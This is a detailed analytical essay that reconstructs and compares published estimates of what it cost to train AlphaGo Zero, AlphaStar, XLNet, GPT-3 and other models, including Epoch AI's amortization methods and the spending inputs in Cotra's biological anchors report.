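|---|---|---|
| 110 million | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| 340 million | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 1.5 billion | $80,000 | $1.6 million |

AI21 wrote these as ranges, such as "$80k - $1.6m". In every row, the low end is the price of one run and the high end is the price of twenty, so the range is not a margin of error. Developers repeat runs because chance affects each result and because they have to try different settings. The low end is therefore the cost of a final run, and the high end is closer to the cost of the whole project, excluding salaries. AI21 thought twenty runs was a fairly modest upper bound, but added that developers could save a lot by experimenting on small models first.

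The figures come from AI21's internal data, so outsiders can't check them directly, but they fit other estimates from the time. Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) puts the cost of training the 340-million-parameter BERT-Large at $6,912, assuming 16 second-generation Cloud TPUs running for four days at $4.50 an hour each.

Grover-Mega, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute built to write and detect fake news, cost $25,000 to train, compared with AI21's figure of $80,000 for a model of that size. Grover-Mega's developers counted $0.30 per core-hour, or $2.40 an hour for an eight-core TPU board, the same as Google's 2020 price for preemptible boards. At the list price of $8.00 an hour, the same training would have cost about $83,000, close to AI21's figure.

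AI21 also made what it called an educated guess about T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google. It estimated that a single run cost "well above $1.3 million" at list price. Assuming two or three runs of the large model and hundreds of small ones, it estimated that the whole project may have cost $10 million. Three large runs at $1.3 million each total $3.9 million, so the remainder must come from the small runs or from the unstated amount by which each large run exceeded $1.3 million. AI21 warned of substantial error bars and didn't show the calculation.

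The guide forecast that costs would keep rising, because larger models worked better than any alternative and people were already discussing models with 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 passed that size the following month. The guide also listed several things that might slow the increase, including cheaper computing and a shortage of useful text. It described combining neural networks with structured knowledge, AI21's own approach, as the most important of these.

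### XLNet and the price of 512 chips

XLNet, a language model from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, caused an argument about cost in June 2019. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) reported in *XLNet* that they trained the large version "on 512 TPU v3 chips" for about 2.5 days. Elliot Turner, the chief executive of Hologram AI, said on Twitter that this cost $245,000. That is the price of 512 units for 60 hours at $8.00 an hour each.

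But $8.00 was the price of a board with four chips. James Bradbury, a researcher at Google, replied that 512 chips make 128 boards, which would cost $61,440. He added that the XLNet team might have meant 512 cores, in which case the run needed only 64 boards and cost $30,720. Synced, which reported the exchange, agreed with the $61,440 figure because the paper says "chips". Turner had made the same mistake as the blogger who estimated $35 million for AlphaGo Zero.

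The amount of arithmetic gives a rough check on the three readings. XLNet-Large is about the size of BERT-Large, and its training took 500,000 steps, each with 2,048 sequences of 512 tokens. So:

- 500,000 × 2,048 × 512 = 5.2 × 10¹¹ tokens;
- 6 × 340 million parameters × 5.2 × 10¹¹ tokens = 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The 512 units would have reached about 2 percent of their peak speed if they were boards, 9 percent if they were chips and 18 percent if they were cores. The true percentages are somewhat higher, because XLNet does extra work for each token that the rule of six leaves out. Boards still look very unlikely, and so does the $245,000 estimate. The arithmetic fits cores slightly better than chips, but the XLNet team wrote "chips" and presumably knew what it had used, so $61,440 is the better estimate. As Synced pointed out, Google was also unlikely to charge its own researchers the full price.

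### How much computation GPT-3 took

OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The paper's appendix calculates the training compute with the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The exact number of parameters is 174.6 billion, and OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

This equals 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about the same as the higher of the two counts for AlphaGo Zero and about one and a half times the estimate for AlphaStar.

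The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the others in the passage. This makes little difference for GPT-3, which has 96 layers, represents each token with 12,288 numbers, and processes up to 2,048 tokens at a time. Even if every layer compared each token with all 2,048, attention would add less than 3 percent to the estimate. The actual addition is smaller because half of the layers compare only some of the tokens.

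The count is much more reliable than those for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar because OpenAI published both numbers needed to calculate it. Nobody who estimated the run's cost seriously disputed the total.

OpenAI said it trained GPT-3 with V100 GPUs, Nvidia's main data-center chip at the time, on part of a "high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". It didn't say how many chips it used or for how long, so anyone estimating the cost had to assume a speed for the V100 and an hourly rate.

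### Lambda's estimate of $4.6 million

The best-known estimate came out within days of the paper. Lambda is a company that sells and rents out GPUs, and its chief science officer wrote a technical summary of GPT-3 for the company's blog. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, assumed that a V100 performs 28 trillion operations per second and costs $1.50 an hour. The steps are:

1. 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP at 28 trillion per second take 1.12 × 10¹⁰ seconds.
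2. That is 355 years on one GPU.
3. 355 years contain 3.11 million hours.
4. At $1.50 an hour, 3.11 million hours cost $4.66 million, which Li gives as $4.6 million.

The 355 years only measure total GPU time. No single GPU could have trained the model, since its parameters take up 700 gigabytes in a 32-bit format and the largest GPU Li mentions had 48 gigabytes of memory. A thousand GPUs would need about 130 days, at the same cost, if they lost no time communicating.

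This is what a customer would hypothetically pay to rent enough V100s for the training run at Lambda's price. Li had no information about what OpenAI paid. In the main text, Li calls Lambda's price the lowest three-year reserved price available, but in a footnote he describes it as the rate for Lambda's own machines, at $12.00 an hour for eight V100s. A customer who needed the chips for a few months would have no use for a three-year contract.

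Lambda also had a commercial interest in the number. Its post says that GPT-3 would cost $4.6 million "even with the lowest priced GPU cloud on the market", meaning Lambda's, and one commenter on Reddit called the estimate an advertisement for that reason. It's hard to say which way this would bias the result, because a high total would attract more attention but a low hourly price would make Lambda's service more appealing. The post lists all its inputs, so a skeptical reader can redo the calculation with different ones.

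### Why 28 trillion operations per second

The V100 has several peak speeds. Li started from 14 trillion operations per second, the peak for 32-bit arithmetic, and doubled it to 28 trillion because the chip handles 16-bit numbers twice as fast. But the V100 also has Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply grids of numbers, which is most of the work in training a language model. These can reach 112 trillion operations per second, eight times the 32-bit peak.

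Li knew about the Tensor Cores but chose not to use their peak speed. In practice, nobody got close to an eightfold speedup. According to a footnote in the post, switching from 32-bit arithmetic to a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit made training a little less than twice as fast for image models and up to four times as fast for some language models, so assuming a doubling was cautious.

Li's 28 trillion is a sensible estimate of the speed of a real run, although Li calls it "theoretical" and derived it in an odd way. It equals 25 percent of the Tensor Cores' peak. That utilization is in the middle of the 15 to 35 percent range that Denain and Wu allow for a newer Nvidia chip, and a little below the 35 percent that Epoch AI applied to every system.

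In September 2020, Li told the technology site TechTalks that the calculation was "extremely simplified" and that the real cost would be above $4.6 million, because GPUs working together lose time in communication. But the V100 can run four times faster than the 28 trillion operations per second that the calculation assumed. The estimate therefore already leaves a lot of room for lost time, and the real cost could have been below $4.6 million.

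### Other speeds and other prices

The hourly rate is just as uncertain as the speed. In the Reddit thread *GPT-3, The $4,600,000 Language Model*, mippie_moe noted that Amazon was renting V100s as spot instances for $0.918 an hour, which would lower the total to about $2.8 million. That price is a poor guide to what anyone could have paid, because spot instances, Amazon's equivalent of Google's preemptible machines, don't suit a run of this kind. Another commenter explained that if one machine in a cluster of fifty drops out, the whole job stops, at least with ordinary training software. A third doubted that Amazon's servers could have trained GPT-3 at any price, because the GPUs need very fast connections to share a model of that size.

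Amazon's regular prices were higher than Lambda's. TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy* gives $10 to $30 an hour, depending on the plan, for an Amazon machine with eight V100s. The top of that range is $3.75 per GPU. The table shows what GPT-3 would have cost at each of the three prices:

| Speed per V100 (trillion operations per second) | Utilization | $0.918 an hour | $1.50 an hour | $3.75 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
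| 14 | 12.5 percent | $5.7 million | $9.3 million | $23.4 million |
| 28 | 25 percent | $2.9 million | $4.7 million | $11.7 million |
| 39 | 35 percent | $2.0 million | $3.3 million | $8.3 million |
| 56 | 50 percent | $1.4 million | $2.3 million | $5.8 million |
| 112 | 100 percent | $0.7 million | $1.2 million | $2.9 million |

The first and last rows are included only for completeness, because a speed of 14 trillion would mean that OpenAI gained nothing from 16-bit arithmetic, and no real run reaches 100 percent. Even 56 trillion is optimistic, because Li's fourfold gain was relative to the speed that training achieved with 32-bit numbers, which would have been below the peak of 14 trillion. Without those two rows and the spot price, renting the hardware would plausibly cost roughly $3 million to $12 million, and most of that spread comes from the choice of cloud provider and contract.

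### The figure of $12 million

The press reported higher figures almost immediately. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected customers in June 2020, VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that the model was estimated to have cost more than $12 million to train. VentureBeat didn't say who had made the estimate or how, and no earlier article has been found that shows a calculation for it.

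The $12 million figure is easy to reproduce, though. Lambda's 3.11 million GPU-hours at Amazon's top rate of $3.75 come to $11.7 million, and the total would pass $12 million if the exact hourly price were slightly above the $30 that TechTalks gave as a rounded figure. If the estimator did something like this, the $12 million and the $4.6 million describe the same amount of GPU time at two different prices, and neither is evidence against the other. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and the two matching $35 million figures for AlphaGo Zero are a reason not to read too much into such agreement.

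Later writers repeated the figures as a range. An article on Dataversity, a site about data management, says that estimates for training GPT-3 run from $4 million to $12 million, again without giving a method. It then extrapolates from this range to a model about a hundred times larger, which it expects to match human accuracy on a set of language tasks. If cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as the article assumes, the larger model would cost $400 million to $1.2 billion. But training compute also depends on the number of tokens, so the proportion holds only if the developer trains the larger model on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3. Training it on ten times as much text would raise the cost another tenfold, a bigger difference than the threefold range in the estimates for GPT-3.

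TechTalks published the highest range, $11.5 million to $27.6 million, and unlike VentureBeat it showed where the numbers came from. An unnamed expert told it that the research leading up to GPT-3 cost 1.5 to 5 times as much as the final run. Multiplying Lambda's $4.6 million by 1.5 gives $6.9 million, and adding the final run gives $11.5 million. The same steps with a multiplier of 5 give $27.6 million. The range exceeds Lambda's figure because it includes research as well as the final run, though it excludes salaries. Its low end is close to VentureBeat's $12 million, but the two figures measure different things.

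The multiplier is the weak point of the estimate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes some of the preparatory work. OpenAI trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens each, partly to test whether performance improved predictably with size. TechTalks left these models out of its range. Together they have 24.9 billion parameters, so they took 14 percent as much computation as the full model, which would cost about $0.7 million at Lambda's rates. AI21 had recommended experimenting on small models to save money, and OpenAI's use of them makes a multiplier of 5 look high. OpenAI must also have had tests and failed runs that it didn't publish, and nobody outside the company could say how much they added to the cost.

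### What OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed

Neither company seems to have published a price. OpenAI came closest when it explained why it had left a mistake in the training data. Its researchers had tried to remove passages that also appeared in the tests they planned to give the model, but a bug caused them to miss some. They didn't fix this because, given the cost of training, "it was not feasible to retrain the model". The run was therefore expensive enough that a company with a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft wouldn't repeat it to correct a known error, but the cost could still have been any figure in the millions.

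Years later, someone in an online discussion recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once put the total cost of GPT-3 at around $20 million, when others were estimating about $10 million for the final run. The amount is within TechTalks' range, but the recollection is weak evidence because the person wasn't sure where Altman had said it.

OpenAI may not have paid a market price. According to VentureBeat, part of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI went into building a supercomputer for AI on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI was therefore spending Microsoft's money on Microsoft's machines, and TechTalks supposed that it was getting a much better deal than an ordinary customer.

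In that situation the cost of the hardware is a better guide than a rental price. TechTalks gives a price of about $130,000 for Nvidia's DGX-1, a server with eight V100s, or $16,250 per GPU. If the servers lasted two years, as Epoch AI assumes, each GPU-hour would cost $0.93, and Lambda's 3.11 million GPU-hours would cost $2.9 million, not counting electricity or the network between servers. To finish in 30 days at Li's speed, OpenAI would have needed about 4,300 GPUs, and buying enough DGX-1 servers to hold them would have cost $70 million.

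## Later estimates of the same runs by a single method

Different people estimated the costs of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar and GPT-3 using different prices and rules, so comparing their estimates is a poor way to find out which run cost more. To address this, Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch AI, applied one method to many systems, first alone in 2023 and then with colleagues in 2024. The main figures in both studies are amortized costs, and they are much lower than the rental estimates.

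### Two years of use per chip

In the 2023 study, Epoch AI assumed that a developer buys a chip, uses it continuously for two years and then replaces it. A run that occupies the chip for a month therefore costs a twenty-fourth of the purchase price. Few papers report chip-hours, so the calculation starts from training compute:

cost = training FLOP ÷ FLOP per dollar

FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP per second ÷ chip price) × utilization × seconds in two years

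The study assumes 35 percent utilization for every system, halfway between the 30 percent that an earlier guide recommended for large language models and the 40 percent it recommended for everything else. Cotra had also assumed two years and 35 percent in the biological anchors report, so the study is not an independent check on either number.

Epoch AI used two methods for the speed and price of the chip. Method 1 takes the average trend across 470 GPUs, in which peak speed per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, and uses its value on the day the model came out. Method 2 uses the speed and price of the GPU the developer actually had. It covers only 48 of the 124 systems, all trained on Nvidia chips, because Cottier had not collected prices for TPUs.

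AlphaGo Zero ran on TPUs, so it has only a Method 1 estimate. In 2017 a dollar bought a peak speed of about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. At 35 percent utilization for 63 million seconds, that gives 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and the run's 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP cost $1.5 million.

Cotra and Davidson's $2.8 million comes from the same FLOP count and a lower figure of 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. According to Epoch AI, a note in Cotra and Davidson's spreadsheet instead gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar, to allow for staff, failed experiments and inefficiency. Cottier couldn't tell whether this was a typo or a leftover from an earlier version. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar, the estimate would have been $33 million. That is close to the two $35 million figures for AlphaGo Zero, but unlike them it would have measured the cost of the whole project.

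For GPT-3, Method 1 gives $0.7 million and Method 2 gives $1.1 million. The average GPU's performance per dollar had about doubled by 2020, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, an older chip from a product line for which Nvidia charges a premium. Method 1 doesn't account for the chip's age or the premium. Epoch AI considered Method 2 more accurate for individual runs and found that Method 1 gives about half as much on average.

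Neither figure includes electricity. Epoch AI calculated GPT-3's electricity cost separately, using an estimate that the run consumed 1,287 megawatt-hours, including cooling and other overheads. At the average US price of $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, that comes to $167,310, or 15 percent of the Method 2 estimate.

### Why GPT-3 costs $1.1 million or $4.6 million

Li's estimate of $4.6 million and the Method 2 estimate of $1.1 million have a lot in common. Both start from 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, and both assume V100s with a peak of 112 trillion operations per second. They differ in only two inputs:

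| Price per GPU-hour | 25 percent utilization | 35 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 (Lambda's rental price) | $4.7 million | $3.3 million |
| $0.52 (purchase price over two years) | $1.6 million | $1.1 million |

The price accounts for a factor of 2.9 and the utilization for a factor of 1.4, which together make about 4.1.

Li was closer on utilization. A 2021 paper by David Patterson and colleagues, cited in an Epoch AI footnote, reported the real speed on OpenAI's behalf as about 25 trillion operations per second, or 22 percent of the peak. The run therefore took about 3.5 million GPU-hours, which raises the Method 2 estimate to $1.8 million and Lambda's to $5.2 million. The reported figure also rules out the faster speeds that would have made it cheaper to rent GPUs for training GPT-3.

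The prices differ partly because they cover different things. The $0.52 is the $9,030 price of one V100 divided by the hours in two years. It covers only the chip, whereas a rental price also covers the server, the network, the building, electricity and the cloud provider's profit. Cottier and colleagues later found that a server with eight V100s cost 1.69 times as much as the eight chips alone, and they added another 23 percent for the network between servers. Those additions raise the hourly cost to $1.07, which accounts for more than half of the gap between $0.52 and $1.50. On this basis GPT-3 cost about $3.9 million including electricity, not far below what Lambda would have charged.

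### Errors in both directions

Epoch AI argued that the rental estimates for GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero were at least twice what the developers paid, because they used the hourly prices charged to outside customers. In August 2022 Google took 55 percent off the price of its newest TPUs for customers who committed to three years, and presumably still made a profit. A company that trains on its own machines should therefore pay less than half the list price.

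Cottier also listed possible errors in his method. It may overestimate costs because large buyers negotiate discounts and because chips get cheaper after their release. He guessed that these two effects together would put the true cost at 0.46 times the Method 2 estimate. But the method also leaves out electricity, other hardware and the profit margin that some developers pay to a cloud provider, which he guessed would double the cost. He was surprised that the corrections almost cancel.

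He then doubled the Method 2 figure anyway, because other people's estimates were so much higher. He estimated that the true cost of a run is about twice that figure, with a 90 percent chance of being between 0.4 and 10 times it. For GPT-3, this gives an estimate of $2.2 million, with a range of $0.4 million to $11 million.

Cottier's doubling is odd, since he had just explained why the other estimates were too high, but the 2024 study gives a better reason for it. He had guessed that servers and networks add 20 percent to the cost of the chips, but for V100s they more than double it. With that change, his corrections put the true cost at about 1.6 times the Method 2 figure.

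The range from 0.4 to 10 is also wider than it needs to be for GPT-3. Cottier built it from uncertainty about four inputs, but two of them, the training compute and the utilization, are known fairly well for GPT-3. He thought the other two, the price of the chips and the length of their useful life, could each be off by a factor of two either way. If those errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 2.7.

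### Charging for lost value

In 2024 Cottier and colleagues replaced the two-year lifetime with depreciation. Hardware loses value because newer chips offer more speed for the same money, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude, or about 28 percent, a year. The cost of a run is the value that its hardware loses while the run lasts:

value at start = purchase price ÷ e^(0.32 × years since the hardware became available)

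cost = value at start × 0.32 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760

The 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The purchase price includes servers and networking, and electricity is a separate item.

For GPT-3 the steps are:

1. A V100 at $11,458, multiplied by 1.69 for the server and 1.23 for the network, costs about $23,800.
2. By the start of training, about 20 months after buyers could get the chip, it is worth $13,900.
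3. It then loses $0.51 of value an hour.
4. Over 3.5 million GPU-hours the loss is $1.8 million.

The hourly figure is almost the same as the $0.52 in the 2023 study, but this is a coincidence. The 2024 method counts twice as much hardware, then charges less for it because the chips were already old and their cost is spread over a longer life. That accounting choice alone determines whether GPT-3's amortized cost is $1.8 million or $3.9 million. I lean towards depreciation, since V100s were still useful well after two years, as OpenAI's use of them in 2020 shows.

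In the first version of their paper, Cottier and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost only $600,000, and called it the most expensive model of its time. If they priced it on first-generation TPUs, which they estimate cost Google about $5,500 each, the formula gives $0.20 per chip-hour, and $600,000 corresponds to just under 3 million chip-hours. That is between the 5.4 million the 2018 blogger assumed and the 1.7 million implied by Huang's 2,000 chips, so the low estimate would come from a low price per chip-hour, not an unusually small run.

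This also explains the $35 million in hardware that Hassabis described. A first-generation TPU, with its share of the server and network, would have cost about $11,000, so $35 million would buy about 3,200 of them. Over 40 days, they could supply 3 million chip-hours. DeepMind could have owned $35 million worth of hardware and used up only $600,000 of its value on the run. If so, Epoch AI's earlier conclusion that the run cost at least $17 million was wrong. The close agreement in chip-hours may be a coincidence, because the TPU price is an estimate.

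AlphaStar's chip-hours are much better documented. Its 1,536 third-generation chips would have cost about $16 million, including servers and networking. If the chips were a year old when training began, 44 days of use would have cost about $460,000, excluding electricity.

Cottier and colleagues found that a depreciation rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year lowers their estimates by 15 percent on average, while a rate of 0.18 raises them by 10 percent. Errors in chip prices and chip-hours matter far more. The researchers consider an amortized estimate accurate to within a factor of three or four for a model trained on GPUs, and a factor of five for one trained on TPUs.

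### The same runs at cloud prices

The cloud estimates by Cottier and colleagues are on average about twice the amortized ones. The team asked cloud providers for quotes and found that customers could negotiate well below the public rate, so by default it used the price for a three-year commitment, even for runs that lasted a month.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual survey of the field, published some of the results, adjusted for inflation:

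| Model | Year | Cost at cloud prices |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $930 |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | $3,288 |
| RoBERTa Large | 2019 | $160,018 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4,324,883 |

The BERT-Large figure is a little under half of the $6,912 that Synced calculated at list price, which is about what a three-year discount would produce. The GPT-3 figure is close to Lambda's $4.6 million and 2.4 times the $1.8 million estimate based on depreciation.

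Developers have published real costs for very few large models, but Cottier and colleagues found two to check their estimates against, both from 2022 and about the size of GPT-3. Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.98 million, based on the hourly rate in its training log. The cloud method gives $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained on a public grant, the final run's share of the grant was about $1.2 million. The cloud method gives $2 million and the amortized method $0.8 million to $0.9 million. The cloud estimate was closer for OPT-175B and the amortized estimate was closer for BLOOM, but the amortized estimate was too low both times. Two models are limited evidence, but they suggest that $1.8 million for GPT-3 is more likely to be too low than too high.

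### Buying the hardware

Cottier and colleagues found from 40 estimates that the acquisition cost is usually 10 to 100 times the amortized cost. The ratio depends on how long the run lasts and how old the hardware is. A month-long run on new chips uses up less than 3 percent of their value, so the purchase price is almost 40 times the cost of the run. The ratio is higher on older chips because they have lost part of their value before the run begins.

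The ratio of hardware cost to amortized cost is about 35 for AlphaStar. For GPT-3 it depends on the length of the run, which OpenAI didn't disclose. Finishing in 30 days at the reported speed would have taken about 4,850 GPUs. At $23,800 each, they would have cost $115 million, or 64 times the amortized cost. The earlier figure of $70 million was based on a higher speed and cheaper servers, and left out the network.

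### Experiments and salaries

GPT-3 is one of four models for which Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole project. To account for development, they multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-3 the factor was at least 1.14, because of the compute used to train its smaller versions. Other projects suggest that it was higher. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the final run, and BLOOM's final run used 37 percent of the project's energy.

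With this multiplier, GPT-3's hardware cost $4 million over the whole project. Dividing by 2.2 gives $1.8 million for the final run, which matches the result of the step-by-step calculation.

The team counted 25 contributors to GPT-3 and assumed that each typically spent a fifth of their time on the project and earned about $330,000 a year including equity, so the staff cost roughly $1.65 million for each year of work. If GPT-3's cost breakdown was within the ranges for the four models (29 to 49 percent for staff and 47 to 64 percent for hardware), the project cost between $6 million and $8.5 million, of which $2 million to $4 million went to staff. Cottier and colleagues warn that the staff figure is the least certain, because nobody knows what OpenAI equity was worth in 2020.

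The TechTalks range of $11.5 million to $27.6 million is higher even without salaries, because it starts from Lambda's rental estimate, which is about two and a half times the amortized cost, and applies a larger multiplier (2.5 to 6).

### Revisions since 2024

Cottier and colleagues revised their paper in February 2025. They cut the number of models in the main analysis from 45 to 41 and removed the sentence that put AlphaGo Zero at $600,000. The figures for GPT-3's development stayed the same.

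The list of models has kept changing. The statistics website Our World in Data republishes the dataset, and at least five systems from 2017 to 2020 that appear in its *Cost (inflation-adjusted)* (2024) are missing from its *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025), including AlphaZero, Microsoft's language model Turing-NLG and OpenAI's image model iGPT-XL. The additions include OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. The study covers only models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, so a new or corrected compute estimate for one model can push another off the list. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar, T5-11B and GPT-3 appear in both versions.

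Epoch AI has not changed the method. It defines training cost in its current database's documentation as the amortized cost of hardware plus the cost of energy, in 2023 dollars. The database includes a cost for only 225 of its 3,731 models.

### The estimates side by side

The table lists the most defensible figures for each meaning of cost. It omits estimates based on a clear mistake, such as $35.4 million for renting AlphaGo Zero's hardware.

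| Final run | List-price rental | Discounted rental | Amortized | Acquisition | All-in project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | about $10 million | – | $0.6 million to $2.8 million | $35 million | – |
| BERT-Large (2018) | $6,912 to $10,000 | $3,288 | – | – | – |
| AlphaStar (2019) | $3.2 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $16 million | – |
| T5-11B (2019) | over $1.3 million | – | – | – | about $10 million at list price |
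| GPT-3 (2020) | $4.6 million to $11.7 million | $4.3 million | $0.7 million to $3.9 million | $115 million if it took 30 days | $6 million to $8.5 million |

Even when one method is applied to both AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, which run cost more depends on the method. The two runs used almost the same amount of computation. Method 1 puts AlphaGo Zero's cost at twice GPT-3's, because AlphaGo Zero was trained earlier, when chips were more expensive. Under the 2024 method, GPT-3 cost three times as much as AlphaGo Zero, because the price of OpenAI's hardware included Nvidia's markup, while Google made its own chips. The 2024 ranking is more believable, since Method 1 is based on the price of an average GPU that neither developer used. GPT-3 was therefore probably the most expensive run as of mid-2020, at about $2 million with hardware costs amortized, or $4 million to $5 million with hardware rented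 at a good rate.

The widest disagreements have different causes. In the next table, each ratio is the higher estimate divided by the lower one, and the columns show the factor that each cause contributes. These factors multiply to give the ratio, so a factor below 1 narrows the gap between the estimates.

| Estimates | Ratio | Price | Utilization | Compute count | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
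| GPT-3, $4.6 million and $1.1 million | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3, $27.6 million and $4.6 million | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| AlphaGo Zero, $35.4 million and $1.5 million | 24 | 25 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaStar, $244 million and $3.24 million | 75 | 8.4 | 0.33 | 22 | 1 |

In the factor of 25 for AlphaGo Zero, a factor of 4 comes from charging the price of four chips for each chip. The remaining factor of 6.3 is the difference between renting a Cloud TPU at list price and owning an average GPU for two years. OpenAI's lower FLOP count would reduce the $1.5 million further, to about $0.7 million.

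AlphaStar is the only run for which the compute count matters most. The factor of 22 probably comes from the 600-agent reading, and the factor of 8.4 from pricing the run on K80s. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the K80s ran at full speed, which lowered their estimate by two thirds. The remaining factor of 1.2 comes from their arithmetic error.

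## The starting figure in the biological anchors report

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on transformative AI (TAI), Cotra (2020) took AlphaStar to be the most expensive published training run and put its cost at about $1 million. That is about a third of the list price of AlphaStar's TPUs and about twice the amortized cost. By the same measures, GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero both cost more than AlphaStar, so AlphaStar was probably the wrong baseline. The mistake matters less than it might seem to, because the spending forecast formally starts from $1 billion in 2025, and the $1 million figure is part of the argument for that number.

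### The billion dollars in 2025

The model's first spending input is $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, and the second is the growth rate after that. Cotra expected spending to quadruple every year up to 2025 and then grow more slowly. The two periods are easy to mix up. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives her growth in willingness to spend as 1.4 times a year, which matches the pace she expected after 2025.

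Cotra gives her reasoning in Part 4 of the report. Hadshar quotes it at length in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of forecasters in a 2022 tournament. Cotra wrote that reaching $1 billion would require spending on the most expensive run to double about every six months. She thought this was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. The arithmetic works if the $1 million figure is for the start of 2020, since ten doublings in five years multiply it by 1,024.

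Cotra also suspected that the largest run was unpublished. She guessed that a company had already used 2 to 8 times AlphaStar's 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model for a product such as Google Translate, at a cost of $2 million to $8 million. She called it "quite likely" that someone would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021.

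| Date | $1 million, doubling every six months | Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | $4 million | at least $20 million |
| End of 2021 | $16 million | at least $80 million |
| End of 2022 | $64 million | – |
| End of 2023 | $256 million | – |
| End of 2024 | $1.02 billion | $1 billion (for 2025) |

The two interim forecasts are five times as high as the line that starts at $1 million. They fit a starting point of about $10 million in mid-2020, slightly above Cotra's highest guess for an unpublished run. If spending had kept doubling every six months from there, it would have passed $1 billion in the second half of 2023. The 2025 figure is therefore consistent with growth slowing after 2021 to one doubling every 10 to 13 months.

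All of these forecasts are for when a developer completes a run. Cotra expected some delay before publication, so the lack of a published paper by the end of 2020 would not have proved her wrong.

Her argument from company budgets supports a figure below $1 billion. According to Hadshar's quotations, she thought several companies would pay for runs costing "a few hundred million dollars" if they could show promising research results, even without much revenue. That is closer to her conservative alternative of $300 million for 2025. To grow from $1 million to $300 million in five years, spending would have to double every 7.3 months. The case for $1 billion depends more on the trend in spending.

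### Reconstructing the $1 million

In 2022 Cotra explained what she had assumed about hardware. She had used the rental price of a V100, about $1 an hour, and assumed that training achieved about a third of the chip's peak speed. Nvidia advertised 125 trillion operations per second for the faster version of the V100, so:

125 × 10¹² × 1/3 × 3,600 ÷ $1 = 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

At that rate, AlphaStar's 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP cost $870,000. The slower version of the chip, with a peak of 112 trillion FLOP per second, gives $970,000. Cotra's figure for 2020 was a round 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which gives $1.3 million. Her spreadsheet with Davidson has 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which is what a V100 would deliver if its peak were exactly 100 trillion FLOP per second. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* also used that peak for the chip. All of these figures give a cost of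 "around $1 million", so the reconstruction is probably right even if the exact peak speed is uncertain.

The same rates can price the other two runs:

| FLOP per dollar | AlphaStar | GPT-3 | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10¹⁷ (Cotra's rounded figure) | $1.3 million | $3.1 million | $3.3 million |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁷ (Cotra and Davidson) | $1.1 million | $2.6 million | $2.8 million |
| 1.5 × 10¹⁷ (V100 with a peak of 125 trillion) | $0.9 million | $2.1 million | $2.2 million |

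AlphaStar is the cheapest in every row. It is still the cheapest if we use OpenAI's lower count of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but only by about a fifth.

The $1 million is a discounted rental price, since $1 an hour is well below what Lambda charged. The rate is also for a V100, a chip that DeepMind didn't use, which at that price offers 2.4 times as much peak speed per dollar as a TPU board at $8 an hour. Cotra's utilization of one third is also higher than the 21 percent that her FLOP count implies for DeepMind's boards. These differences in speed per dollar and utilization account for the whole gap between $870,000 and the list price of $3.24 million.

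### Why AlphaStar

The drafting dates explain part of the choice. Cotra did most of the work between about May 2019 and July 2020. DeepMind published the final version of AlphaStar in October 2019, and GPT-3 didn't appear until the end of May 2020, so for most of that time AlphaStar was the obvious recent example of a very large training run.

But Cotra kept revising the report after GPT-3 came out. She dated Part 3 July 2020, mentioned GShard, a Google translation model from that June, and discussed GPT-3 in the report. Most likely, she wrote the AlphaStar figures before GPT-3 existed and never replaced them.

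Timing can't explain the omission of AlphaGo Zero, which was two years older than AlphaStar. It looks like an oversight.

Neither omission weakens the billion-dollar input much. Cotra had guessed that unpublished runs took 2 to 8 times as much computation as AlphaStar. GPT-3 took 2.4 times as much, so she had already allowed for a run of that size.

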